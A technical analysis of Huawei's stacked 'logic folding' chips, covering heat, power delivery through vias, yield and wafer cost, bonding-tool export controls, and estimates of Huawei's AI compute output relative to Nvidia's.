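*A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) explains why stacking logic on logic is harder than stacking memory on logic. Memory layers usually give off less heat than the processor, but two stacked logic layers can both be hot. The review cites an analysis of a commercial processor in which simply folding a fast CPU into several layers raised its thermal stress. Dividing the CPU with heat in mind made the increase considerably smaller.

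Even memory causes heat problems when stacked on a powerful processor. *A3D-MoE* (2025) proposes an accelerator for large language models with twelve layers of memory above the logic. The memory lies between the logic and the heat spreader, so the logic's heat has to pass through all twelve layers. The designers used simulations to find the highest system power that kept the memory below 95 °C, the limit in the industry's specifications, and then calculated how fast the accelerator could run at that power.

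Imec simulated a similar arrangement in 2025, with four stacks of high-bandwidth memory on top of a GPU. Without countermeasures, the GPU reached about 140 °C, compared with roughly 70 °C in the usual layout, where the memory sits beside the processor. Imec lowered the simulated temperature to about 71 °C by rearranging the stack, cooling it from both sides and slowing the GPU. Halving the clock speed cut the peak from about 120 °C to below 100 °C, but made training an AI model take 28% longer. The simulation covered memory stacked on logic, which is easier to cool than logic stacked on logic.

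Uneven heat makes the problem worse than the average power suggests. *Thermal Implications of Non-Uniform Power in BSPDN-Enabled 2.5D/3D Chiplet-based Systems-in-Package* (2025) models cache stacked on a logic die of about 2.7 cm², made with a future 1 nm-class process. It first spreads the heat evenly over each core, then uses realistic maps with hot spots. *Resolving the Thermal Labyrinth inside 3D-IC Stacks* (2026) assumes 50 W/cm² in one die and 10 W/cm² in the other, but adds a small hot spot of up to 1,000 W/cm².

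He Tingbo's argument about voltage applies to AI chips. AI work divides well among many slow units, and the Kirin's AI unit showed the largest saving. Suppose a designer stacks two identical dies and gives each half the power a single die would use, so that the cooler has no extra heat to remove. Power is proportional to V² × clock speed, so if the voltage could fall in step with the clock, each die would run at the cube root of one half, or 79% of full speed. Together they would do 1.59 times as much work as the single die.

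Real chips can't lower their voltage that far without becoming unreliable, so the gain would be smaller. A second layer on a chip already at its heat limit therefore gives well under twice the computing power while using twice the silicon. Heat may be one reason Huawei doesn't plan to fold its Ascend AI chips until about 2030.

### Getting the heat out

The simplest remedy is to choose carefully where each circuit goes. Huawei left high-power circuits unfolded and kept the hottest blocks away from each other, according to ZeR0's translation of the July paper. Putting the computing die next to the cooling, with the cache behind it, also helps. AMD switched to this arrangement in 2024 with its Ryzen 7 9800X3D, which has the extra cache under the processor cores instead of on top. This approach limits how much a designer can fold, because the circuits that use a lot of power to send signals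 over long wires gain the most from folding but are also among the hottest.

Thinner silicon conducts heat to the next layer more easily, but it spreads less heat sideways, away from hot spots. In *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design*, which describes an earlier generation of stacked chips, the hot spot was about 50 °C hotter in thinned layers than in silicon of ordinary thickness at the same power density. A designer would therefore do better to thin only the die that needs vias and leave the one beside the cooler thick.

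Better materials could help on both counts. *Resolving the Thermal Labyrinth inside 3D-IC Stacks* compares ordinary silicon with silicon carbide and diamond, which conduct heat roughly three times and more than ten times as well, respectively. It also models wiring and bonding layers that conduct heat better, for example because of a different insulator between the wires. That would lower the largest thermal resistance between the two layers, but chipmakers choose those insulators for their low capacitance, and a replacement with higher capacitance would undo some of what folding saves.

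Heat may cross the bond less easily as its connections shrink. Huawei plans to reduce the pad spacing from 1.5 µm to 1 µm in the 2027 Kirin and later to 720 nm. *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* warns that smaller copper features conduct heat less well and that the boundaries between materials matter more. *Thermal conductance across bonded SiOx-SiOx interfaces in hybrid bonding process* (2026) examines oxide surfaces joined at 250 °C, a temperature low enough to protect the finished circuits, and stresses the need to avoid defects such as tiny gaps and weak contact. Both studies measure heat flow by warming a thin metal film with laser pulses and tracking how quickly it cools.

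Liquid could also flow through the chip. In a 2026 review of chip cooling, 周君年, 周烽 and 岳圣瀛 list built-in liquid channels and coolants that boil as they absorb heat among promising research directions. Channels etched into the back of the die nearest the cooler would remove some of the material between the transistors and the liquid, reducing the 0.3 resistance that causes most of the heating in the AI example.

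Water channels between the layers would cool the far layer directly, but they conflict with fine connections. A channel deep enough to carry a useful flow might need 100 µm of silicon. Given the usual limit on how deep a narrow via can go, vias through that silicon would have to be 5 to 10 µm wide, several times as wide as Huawei's. The layers would also no longer touch face to face, so signals would have to go through those vias instead of the 1.5 µm bonds that make folding worthwhile.

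## How does the electricity reach the upper and lower layers?

The upper layer of a stacked chip, next to the cooler, is the coolest but also the hardest to supply with electricity. Power enters from below, through the circuit board and the package, so the upper layer's current has to pass through the lower layer. In the Kirin 9050 Pro, the upper layer does most of the computing.

### Why low-voltage chips need so much current

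Power is voltage times current, so a 1,000 W AI chip running at 0.7 V draws 1,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 1,430 A. A European household socket supplies at most 16 A. Designers keep the voltage low because the energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to the square of the voltage. At the same total power, though, a lower voltage means a higher current. In *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers*, Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi (2026) expect processors to draw 2,000 A or more by 2028.

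All that current passes through copper that has some resistance, which costs both voltage and power:

voltage drop = current × resistance

power lost = current² × resistance

In most servers today, voltage regulators beside the processor convert the supply to less than 1 V, and the full current then runs sideways through the board. According to Zahner and colleagues, moving the regulators directly underneath the processor can cut the path's resistance by a factor of up to 19, to as little as 5 to 7 millionths of an ohm. If both figures describe the same design, the sideways path has a resistance of about 95 to 133 millionths of an ohm. At 1,430 A, it would lose 195 to 270 W as heat, compared with 10 to 14 W for the path from below.

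The voltage drop matters because a transistor's current depends on how far the supply voltage (V) exceeds its threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. A gate's delay is commonly approximated as proportional to V ÷ (V − threshold)^1.3. With a threshold of 0.3 V, a drop from 0.70 to 0.67 V increases the delay by about 6%. At 0.55 V, the voltage of the Kirin's AI unit in Huawei's low-power test, the same 0.03 V drop increases it by about 12%. The slowest gate limits the clock speed, so designers either slow the clock or raise the voltage for the whole circuit. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.73 V takes about 9% more power.

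*Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual allowance for all disturbances at 10% of the supply voltage. Only 2 to 3 percentage points of that are for the steady drop, and most of the rest covers sudden changes in load. With a 0.7 V supply, the steady allowance is 14 to 21 millivolts (mV).

### Two layers through one footprint

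If the 1,000 W chip is flat and has the maximum area of about 850 mm², it draws 1.7 A per square millimetre. Folding it into half the footprint at the same power doubles that to 3.4 A. Yue and colleagues expect stacked systems to need much more power than today's chips but to have a similar number of pins to deliver it.

Huawei addresses the heat problem by using less power. This also reduces the current, but by a smaller share because the voltage falls too. In Huawei's test, the Kirin's fastest core used 41% less power while its voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 V, so its current fell by 28% (0.59 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.72). The core's footprint shrank by 37.5%, so each square millimetre carries about 15% more current than before, even though it gives off slightly less heat. The AI unit does better, with 47% less current over a larger footprint.

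Current reaches the Kirin's upper layer by entering the back of the lower die, rising through vias in its silicon, and crossing the bond into the upper die's wiring. The bond is not the bottleneck, because the great majority of its connections carry no signals and instead balance the power supply of the two layers, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). The vias are much scarcer, with roughly one for every 600 connections in the bond.

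A via's resistance follows from its size. Copper has a resistivity of about 0.017 ohm-micrometres, and a via 1.5 µm wide and 30 µm long, about the largest that fits Huawei's description, has a cross-section of 1.77 µm²:

0.017 × 30 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 0.29 ohms

The Kirin has about 660 vias per square millimetre. Suppose an AI chip had the same density and used three-quarters of its vias for power, half to bring current in and half to take it back. If the upper layer draws half of the 1,430 A over 425 mm², each square millimetre needs 1.7 A through about 250 vias, or 6.7 milliamps each. The voltage drops by about 2 mV on the way in and 2 mV on the way out. That is a fifth to a quarter of the steady allowance, not counting the drop in either die's wiring.

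The vias alone therefore don't rule out a two-layer AI chip, but they leave less room for voltage drops elsewhere. A spot that draws five times the average current would lose 20 mV in its vias. Doubling the number of vias would halve the drop, but they would then take up about 16% of the lower layer's area instead of the Kirin's 8%. As with heat, the drops add up with more layers, because the lowest vias carry the current for every layer above. If each layer draws 715 A, the top layer's drop grows from 4 mV with two layers to 12 mV with three and 24 mV with four, which exceeds the steady allowance.

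Smaller vias can help if the silicon gets thinner too. Halving both the width and the length of a via doubles its resistance, but four times as many fit in the same area, so the total resistance halves. But thinner silicon spreads heat away from hot spots less effectively.

How high a via reaches also matters. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* recommends that power vias in high-power chips stand on a regular grid and run through all the wiring levels, because ordinary wiring can't carry large currents upwards. Signal vias then have to fit between them. Phone chips need far fewer power vias. Huawei's vias currently end one level below the top metal, and He Tingbo plans to end them at the sixth level, which would free more than 30% of the upper wiring for signals. Current would then have to travel up through the remaining levels in ordinary wires, which is probably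 acceptable in a phone but much less attractive in an AI chip.

Each die also has its own power grid, because the factory makes the two dies separately. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research*, a design-software paper from January 2026, models a face-to-face stack with the two grids isolated so that each layer can have its own voltage. This could suit the Kirin, whose layers appear to come from different processes. In 聯合新聞網's *華為首款邏輯折疊晶片量產 麒麟9050系列晶體管密度增53%*, Huawei's Xu Songyu lists compensating for process differences among the remaining challenges. But a separate supply for the upper layer needs its own vias through the lower one.

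### How vias wear out

Electrons moving through a thin conductor slowly push its atoms along with them, an effect called electromigration. Signal wires are less affected because their current keeps reversing. Power vias and solder bumps carry current in one direction for years, so atoms leave one end and pile up at the other. When a gap opens in a via, its resistance rises and neighbouring vias carry some of its current.

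At 6.7 milliamps each, the vias in the example carry about 3.8 milliamps per square micrometre. A common rule of thumb for copper is to stay below about 10, so the average via is safe, but a via under a hot spot that draws five times as much current is not. By Black's equation, the standard formula for this kind of wear, doubling the current density cuts a conductor's life to about a quarter.

Heat does even more damage. In the AI example from the previous section, folding raised the hottest part of the chip from 75 to about 118 °C. With an activation energy of 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper, that temperature rise alone would shorten the life of the vias by a factor of about 27. The vias themselves add only about 3 W of heat in the whole chip.

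### Huawei's argument from geometry

He Tingbo argues that AI chips will have to be stacked because a chip's area grows faster than its edge. High-bandwidth memory and the circuits that connect to other chips line the edges of the logic die, and voltage regulators surround the package. If the die has sides of length N, its computing capacity grows with N², but the data and power that can enter from the sides grow only with N. For example, enlarging a die from 400 to 800 mm² doubles its computing capacity but lengthens its edge by only 41%. Huawei's solution, 3D Folding, connects power and memory through the chip's surfaces, so that the power and data it can take in also grow with N².

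The argument about data applies to Nvidia and AMD as much as to Huawei, since their chips also have memory along the edges. Futurum Group's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership* describes Huawei, Intel and TSMC as responding to the same limit on how much data a chip can move.

The argument for stacking logic is weaker for power. Large processors usually lie face down on solder bumps spread across the whole die, so current already enters through the die's surface. The crowding at the edge occurs further out, where current from regulators on the board has to reach the area under the chip. Any company can reduce this crowding by putting regulators under the chip, without stacking logic.

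Stacking also leaves less surface for delivering power to each circuit. A second layer doubles the computing capacity over a footprint without adding surface, and one of the stack's two outer faces has to go to the cooler. The regulators are larger than the chips they would feed. Of the designs from 2020 to 2025 that Zahner and colleagues compare, the most compact for its current delivers 0.71 A per square millimetre and is 8.4 mm tall. Supplying 1,430 A would take about 2,000 mm² of these regulators, nearly five times the footprint of the folded chip, so much of the current would still have to travel sideways.

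### Regulators and capacitors inside the package

One way around this is to bring power in at a higher voltage and convert it just before use. Yue and colleagues describe systems in which regulators on the board lower 48 V to an intermediate voltage, traditionally 12 V but as low as 1.8 V in recent work, and a second set inside the package lowers it to the voltage the chip needs. Delivering 1,000 W at 1.8 V takes 556 A instead of 1,430 A, so the same path loses only about 15% as much power. A stacked chip would gain most if the vias carried the higher voltage and the upper layer did the final conversion.

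Regulators also waste power. A 2 kW system with 90% efficient regulators loses over 200 W in them. The most demanding circuits need regulators close by, which adds heat next to the hottest parts of the chip. The material under the chips also limits which regulators will work. Good inductors are hard to build in a silicon interposer, so regulators there have to rely on capacitors, while glass and organic bases can hold inductors.

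Capacitors help with sudden changes in current. According to Zahner and colleagues, a processor going from idle to full load can increase its current by 2,000 A or more per microsecond. Regulators typically take about a microsecond to react, and capacitors on the board don't help with changes faster than about a tenth of a microsecond. At 2,000 A per microsecond, the current rises by 200 A in the first tenth of a microsecond, and the chip uses about 10 microcoulombs of charge. Supplying that charge with a voltage dip of no more than 50 mV takes about 200 microfarads of capacitance (10 µC ÷ 0.05 V), most of it on the chip or in the package.

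Capacitors etched as deep trenches into silicon store 300 to 1,500 nanofarads per square millimetre, so 200 microfarads would take up 130 to 670 mm², roughly the area of a large chip. Capacitors made from ordinary transistors store only 1 to 3 nanofarads over the same area and would need nearly a whole wafer. In the review's simulations, placing the regulator under the die instead of 50 mm away nearly halved the inductance of the current's path, but the response to fast changes still depended largely on the capacitors.

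The lower layer of a stack is a natural place for regulators and capacitors. AMD already builds capacitors into the base dies of its AI chips, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Bùi describes the Kirin's lower die without mentioning regulators or added capacitors. He Tingbo lists integrated regulators and power delivered from the back of the wafer as future steps for AI chips. He Tingbo also reports "improved power-delivery stability" in one folded part of the Kirin but gives no voltage.

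### Power from the back of the wafer

In a conventional chip, power and signals share the wiring on the front of the wafer. Current passes down through more than a dozen levels of increasingly fine wires before it reaches a transistor. The power lines also take up room. On N+3, Ahmad and Wagner measured power lines 55 nm wide on the lowest wiring level, more than twice the width of the signal wires beside them and about a quarter of the cell's height.

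Backside power delivery moves the power lines behind the transistors, where they can be short and thick. In the 2 nm design technology that *Design Space Exploration of Backside Clock Meshes* (2026) models, the metal on the back has 3.5 times lower resistance. Intel sells chips with its version, PowerVia, on the 18A process. TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, connects the back wiring directly to the transistors and will arrive with the A16 process. *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！* (大原, 2026) gives A16's gains as 8 to 10% more speed at the same power or 15 to 20% less power at the same speed, and suggests that the new power delivery accounts for most of them. Samsung is also pursuing the method, according to *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm* (Fan, 2026).

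SMIC has no backside power in production. Ahmad and Wagner found none in N+3 and expect it no earlier than their hypothetical N+5. Chinese researchers are working on related ideas with state funding. *A Tale of Two Sides of Wafer* (2025), for example, is a design study of chips with signal wiring on both sides.

In a face-to-face stack, backside power would mainly help the lower layer. Its back already faces the package, so its transistors could draw current from wires directly beneath them. The upper layer's back faces the cooler, and power connections there would impede heat flow, so the upper layer would still have to draw its current through the lower one. The vias carrying that current would have to pass through the lower layer's new back wiring. *Design Space Exploration of Backside Clock Meshes* points out that in designs with power lines buried under the transistors, every via from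 back to front cuts one of those lines.

To reach the transistors from behind, the factory also has to remove nearly all of the silicon behind them, which leaves little to spread the lower layer's heat sideways. If the factory bonds the two wafers first, the upper one can support the lower one during thinning. But all the work on the back then has to be done at temperatures low enough not to damage the copper bonds, and a mistake ruins two finished wafers instead of one.

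## What does stacking do to yield, cost and the supply of wafers?

Stacking makes a chip denser, but it does not help a factory make more transistors. A two-layer chip uses two pieces of silicon, and each has gone through the full sequence of printing, etching and deposition. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month can cut them into flat chips or join them into 5,000 pairs. It makes the same number of transistors either way, minus any it loses in bonding the pairs.

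Stacking reduces the number of phone chips Huawei can get from a wafer. About 449 unstacked Kirin 9030 Pros, at 140 mm² each, fit on one wafer. About 525 of the stacked Kirin 9050 Pro's smaller dies fit, but each chip needs two, so a wafer provides enough for only about 260 chips. By Huawei's density figures, the new chip holds about a third more transistors, so each wafer still provides fewer transistors in total.

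Stacking can still make sense. A phone has little room for a larger flat chip, and the shorter wires in a stack let Huawei raise the clock speed or lower the voltage. Bonding memory onto logic also gives a chip more bandwidth than it can get through its edges. But a company with a fixed number of wafers will generally get more computing power from flat chips. He Tingbo's test for adding a layer is based only on delays and leaves out the price of the second wafer.

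### What happens when nobody tests the dies first

Bonding whole wafers joins every die to the one opposite it, even if one or both are defective. At the illustrative rate of 0.2 flaws per cm² used earlier for SMIC, about 45% of 400 mm² dies work, so both dies work in only about 20% of the pairs (0.45 × 0.45).

Two wafers carry 286 such dies, of which about 128 work. Packaging the working dies side by side, as in Huawei's Ascend 950, makes 64 two-die chips. Bonding the two wafers together without first testing the dies makes 143 pairs, of which 29 work, and the other 70 good dies are bonded to defective ones.

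The yield formula gives the same 20% for a flat 800 mm² die as for a stacked pair, because either works only if all 800 mm² of its silicon is free of fatal flaws. Folding a 400 mm² circuit into two 200 mm² layers would therefore leave its yield at 45% if it needed no extra silicon. Huawei's folded CPU core needed about 25% more silicon, which at this size would cut the yield to 37%.

This favours small chips, and Epoch AI gives it as one reason Huawei started with phones. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, about half of the untested pairs do. With the same number of flaws per mm², about 1% of pairs of 800 mm² dies would work, before counting bonding failures. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones, which gives it enough volume to find and fix problems on its bonding line.

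Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would raise the output of those two wafers from 29 stacks to as many as 64. Bonding speed is not much of an obstacle for dies this large, since a machine that places 2,000 dies an hour could fill about 31 wafers in that time, with 64 dies each. Testing is harder because a folded die may contain only half of a circuit, with signals that start on one layer and end on the other, so designers have to add test circuits that stand in for the missing half. The bonding pads are also too small for ordinary probe needles, which would scratch a surface that has to be almost perfectly flat, so testers need separate, larger pads.

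A factory that bonds whole wafers can still test them first and pair wafers with faulty dies in the same places, but this raises yield only a little if the defects are randomly located.

Using an older process for the second layer also helps. The lower die of the Kirin 9050 Pro appears to use SMIC's N+2, which needs fewer difficult patterning steps than N+3. That die also holds the cache, which is easy to repair because designers include spare rows and columns of memory. At Epoch AI's flaw rate, 73% of the Kirin's 121 mm² dies would work, as would 53% of pairs of dies stacked without testing them first. If spare rows could repair half the flaws in the lower die, about 62% of pairs would work.

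But mixing processes also causes new kinds of failure. He Tingbo writes that transistors and wiring differ much more between two wafers than within one, and that this mostly affects the clock and the "hold-time" margin. Hold time is how long a flip-flop's input must stay steady after each clock tick. If a fast upper wafer sends new data to a lower wafer whose clock tick arrives late, the new data can overwrite the old too soon. Slowing the clock helps only signals that arrive late, so the chip fails at any speed unless added circuits can adjust the timing.

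### What Huawei's "~100%" covers

He Tingbo reports a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy". The figure appears in a list with the bonding pitch, the alignment and the vias, so it is almost certainly the yield of the connections between the layers.

Spare connections make that claim believable. At least 5 million of the Kirin's bonds carry signals. If one bond in 10 million failed at random, 39% of chips would have at least one broken signal. Giving every signal two bonds would almost eliminate the problem, because a signal would be lost only if both failed. But a dust particle can hold the wafers apart over many pads at once, so each spare has to sit some distance from the bond it protects.

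The vias need repair as well. Huawei reports a failure rate below 100 per million and a repair rate of 99.9%. At those rates, a chip with 80,000 vias would average fewer than eight bad ones, and after repair fewer than one chip in a hundred would still have a fault.

None of this fixes flaws in the transistors or fine wiring of either die. On the assumptions above, even with perfect bonding, the 400 mm² pairs would still yield 20% and the Kirin pairs roughly 53 to 62%.

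Huawei has not published a yield for the finished chip. UDN reports that each die should yield better than the larger Kirin 9030 Pro, but that the stacked package probably still yields poorly because stacking two dies is complex. A low yield could explain Huawei's decision to use the chip only in its top models, but so could a shortage of wafers. Bernstein called the chip an underestimated breakthrough but listed yield among the problems Huawei still has to solve for large-scale production.

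### Is stacking cheaper than shrinking?

Huawei has not published a cost per transistor either, so any comparison must start from outside estimates of wafer prices. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that TSMC charged $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer and $16,988 for a 5 nm one. In early 2025, Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies estimated that a 3 nm-class wafer cost about $18,000. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for comparable processes.

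Dividing each wafer price by the number of transistors that would fit on a 300 mm wafer gives a rough cost per transistor. The N+3 row adds SMIC's premium to TSMC's 7 nm price, and that total is probably too low because N+3 is newer and harder to make.

| Process | Estimated wafer price | Density (Bohr metric, MTr/mm²) | Cost per billion transistors, before yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 7 nm | $9,346 | 91 | $1.45 |
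| TSMC 5 nm | $16,988 | 138 | $1.74 |
| TSMC 3 nm-class | about $18,000 | 224 | $1.14 |
| SMIC N+3 | $13,100–14,000 | 113 | $1.63–1.75 |

He Tingbo argues that transistors at the most advanced nodes are no longer getting cheaper. The estimates for the step from 7 to 5 nm fit this claim, but the 3 nm estimate does not. However, the estimates come from different years, and the 5 nm price is from that process's first year. By these estimates, a transistor on N+3 costs about one and a half times as much as one on TSMC's 3 nm, and TSMC's better yields would widen the gap.

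Stacking can't lower N+3's cost per transistor. Two wafers hold twice as many transistors and cost twice as much, and the factory must also pay for thinning, vias and bonding. Huawei's 25% extra silicon would raise the cost of a folded core's transistors to more than $2 per billion. Epoch AI expects that a folded chip with the density of a 1.4 nm process would have lower yield, higher cost and worse power efficiency than a real 1.4 nm chip.

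Huawei claims instead that folding cuts costs by 30%, according to Sohail in *Huawei Adopts “LogicFolding Design” Technology For Its Future Kirin Chipsets*. Sohail is sceptical because each layer still needs expensive multi-patterning. Whether the claim is reasonable depends on what folding is compared with. Folding raised the Kirin's density by 54%, while even SMIC's hypothetical N+5 would be only 44% denser than N+3 and would need new wiring on the back of the wafer. Folding could well be 30% cheaper than N+5, but it can't be 30% cheaper than making the same circuit unfolded on N+3 unless the smaller package saves a lot of money.

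Money is not the main obstacle. At $14,000 a wafer and Epoch AI's flaw rate, the silicon in a working flat Kirin costs about $45 and in a folded one about $100. The difference is about 2% of the price of the Mate XT 2. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory. Its two logic dies cost roughly $440 at 0.2 flaws per cm². Replacing each die with an untested stack would raise that to about $1,900, still less than a tenth of the price.

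The same change would double the logic in each chip but use 4.4 times as many wafers per chip. Testing the dies before stacking them could cut that to about twice as many. Huawei could afford the extra silicon, but it shares SMIC's advanced lines with other customers waiting for capacity.

### Who makes the bonding machines?

China can still buy most of the machines that join two wafers. The table follows Epoch AI's list.

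| Step | Main makers | Export controls on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Joining whole wafers | EV Group | none |
| Placing single dies | Besi, Applied Materials | none |
| Holding wafers during thinning and aligning them | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | none |
| Inspecting the bond | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | none |
| Grinding the silicon thin | Disco, Accretech | limited |
| Etching the vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | on Lam's machines only |
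| Filling the vias with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | yes |

These entries cover types of machine, regardless of who buys them. Huawei and SMIC are both on the American blacklist, so Applied Materials and KLA need a licence to sell to them even when the machine itself is uncontrolled. Austria's EV Group has more freedom, and it makes the type of bonder Huawei's method depends on most. EV Group could lose that freedom if Congress passes the House version of the MATCH Act, because any controlled American component in a bonder for a listed factory could then bring the machine under American rules.

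B.W. Yang, a Taiwanese professor, described strict controls in TechSoda, but the list contradicts him on machines that place single dies. Sales figures fit Epoch AI's account better. China's share of revenue at Besi, the leading Dutch maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Besi also sells other packaging machines, so the figures don't show how many hybrid bonders went to China.

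Huawei needs the two wafers to line up within 0.5 µm. If the pads are half as wide as their 1.5 µm spacing, a 0.5 µm error leaves a third of each pad's width in contact and a gap of only 0.25 µm to the next pad. EV Group's best machines are far more accurate, with errors below 40 nm in imec's test. Chinese bonders will need to improve as Huawei tightens the spacing. At its planned 720 nm, the same proportions would allow an error of only 0.24 µm.

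The newsletter writer Damnang argues that polishing, the step before bonding, limits production more than the bonder does, and that Applied Materials has a clear lead over Japan's Ebara in polishing for hybrid bonds. China's main polishing company is Hwatsing. Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Yang says that tools from Naura and Piotech, which had support from a state investment fund, can handle the 1.5 µm spacing. Neither company's yield in volume production is public.

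Chinese companies also have relevant experience. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, and the packaging companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects, so YMTC's success doesn't guarantee good yields on a processor. Epoch AI expects export controls to matter more when Huawei tries to improve yields or add a third layer, since more layers need more vias.

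### Designing two layers as one circuit

Ordinary chip-design software places cells on a single plane. Engineers can use it for a chip with memory on one layer and logic on the other by designing each die separately and agreeing where the connections go. This method works poorly when a chain of gates crosses between the layers, because moving a gate on one die changes the timing on both.

According to He Tingbo, the programs would instead have to assign individual cells to a layer, place the cells on both layers at once using a single measure of quality, and then check every path that crosses the bond. The checks have to include the resistance and capacitance of the bonds, the space that vias take up and the differences between wafers. Those differences multiply the number of cases to check. If each wafer can turn out fast, typical or slow, a flat design has three cases, two layers have nine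 and three layers have 27, before counting differences in temperature and voltage.

Huawei says it has preliminary tools of its own that give useful results. In 2026, Peking University researchers announced a prototype that addresses one part of the problem, laying out several layers together.

Designing a chip takes much more software than a layout program, and the blacklist keeps Huawei from buying the rest from Synopsys and Cadence. Chinese software was good enough for several generations of flat Kirins, but Ahmad and Wagner suspect its limits are one reason SMIC's N+3 seems to offer only one type of logic cell. The Kirin 9050 Pro is relatively easy for design software to handle because it mostly puts caches under the circuits that use them. Folding dense logic over dense logic, as Huawei plans, would rely much more on tools that are still prototypes.

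## How large is the gap in AI computing power, and could stacking close it?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia makes about four times as many AI chips, and they are on average nearly seven times as powerful. Stacking could make Huawei's Ascend chips more powerful but would not increase the number it makes. Nvidia will also probably stack the logic of its AI chips about two years before Huawei does.

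### Counting in H100s

AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. AI chips calculate with numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits (FP16, FP8 and FP4), and halving the length reduces precision but roughly doubles the speed. At FP8, the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second (TFLOPS). Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, performs about 1,000, so it counts as about half an H100-equivalent.

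The Ascend 910C of 2025 doesn't support FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at FP16. SemiAnalysis gives 300,000 TFLOPS at 16 bits for a cluster of 384 of these chips, or 781 each, against 989 for the H100. By this measure a 910C has 0.79 times the performance of an H100, a higher ratio than that of the chip that replaced it. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, noticed the same drop in Huawei's roadmap, which came with the smaller logic dies. On FP8 work the newer chip is faster, because a 910C would run at its FP16 speed and reach only 0.39 of the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS.

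Nvidia's B300, which came out in 2025, performs 13,500 TFLOPS at FP4, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2,000. Epoch AI had earlier put the gap between Nvidia's B200 and the 910C at only about three times.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production from how much memory Huawei can get, because every AI chip needs memory. The first three columns below are its median estimates for 2026. The last column multiplies them by the values above, and its entries add up to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000 H100-equivalents.

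| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia should make 5.9 million chips in the same year, mostly B300s and the newer Rubin, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. The average Nvidia chip would equal 3.9 H100s and the average Ascend 0.59, making the Nvidia chip 6.6 times as powerful. Nvidia would also make 3.9 times as many chips, so its total computing power would be about 26 times that of the Ascends.

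The figure for smuggled memory is the weakest. Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte and called the result highly speculative. Even without any smuggled memory, Huawei would make 80,000 fewer 950DTs and about 150,000 fewer 910Cs, and its share would fall only from 3.8% to about 3.1%. At the end of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei, its share reaches 6%.

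### Why other estimates look so different

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei made 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is almost the same, but it uses some of SemiAnalysis's supply figures. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million in 2026. CFR, which argues for keeping the export controls, found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's.

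Some estimates of Chinese computing power are several times larger because they count everything Chinese companies can use, including chips from earlier years, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign data centres they rent remotely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips, leaving roughly 3 million H100-equivalents from Chinese ones. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a total of about 2.8 million on a similar basis.

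The Institute for Progress also gives the United States a roughly 16-fold lead over China in computing power for training AI, smaller than Nvidia's 26-fold lead over Huawei. That makes sense because China fills part of its gap with Nvidia chips. Huawei's output is the better guide to whether China can replace foreign chips.

### Why memory is the tightest limit

SMIC could make more logic dies than Huawei can get memory for. At the illustrative flaw rate used earlier, one wafer makes about 32 Ascend 950s or ten 910Cs, so all of Huawei's 2026 production would take about 6,400 wafers a month, or about a fifth of even the low estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. SMIC also makes other products on those lines, but more logic dies alone would not produce more finished Ascends with HBM.

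Epoch AI assumes the 950DTs with Chinese HBM have 96 GB each, so 240,000 of them need 23 million GB. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have about 288 GB each, so they need 1.7 billion GB, or 74 times as much. Epoch AI's full model gives a ratio of 73.

Most of China's HBM supply comes from CXMT, the country's largest maker of DRAM, from which HBM is built. According to SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI, CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026, falling to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it, plus everything from a smaller maker, XMC. It also assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Because of that delay, and because CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year,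 the estimate for 2026 is a quarter of what a full year at that rate would suggest.

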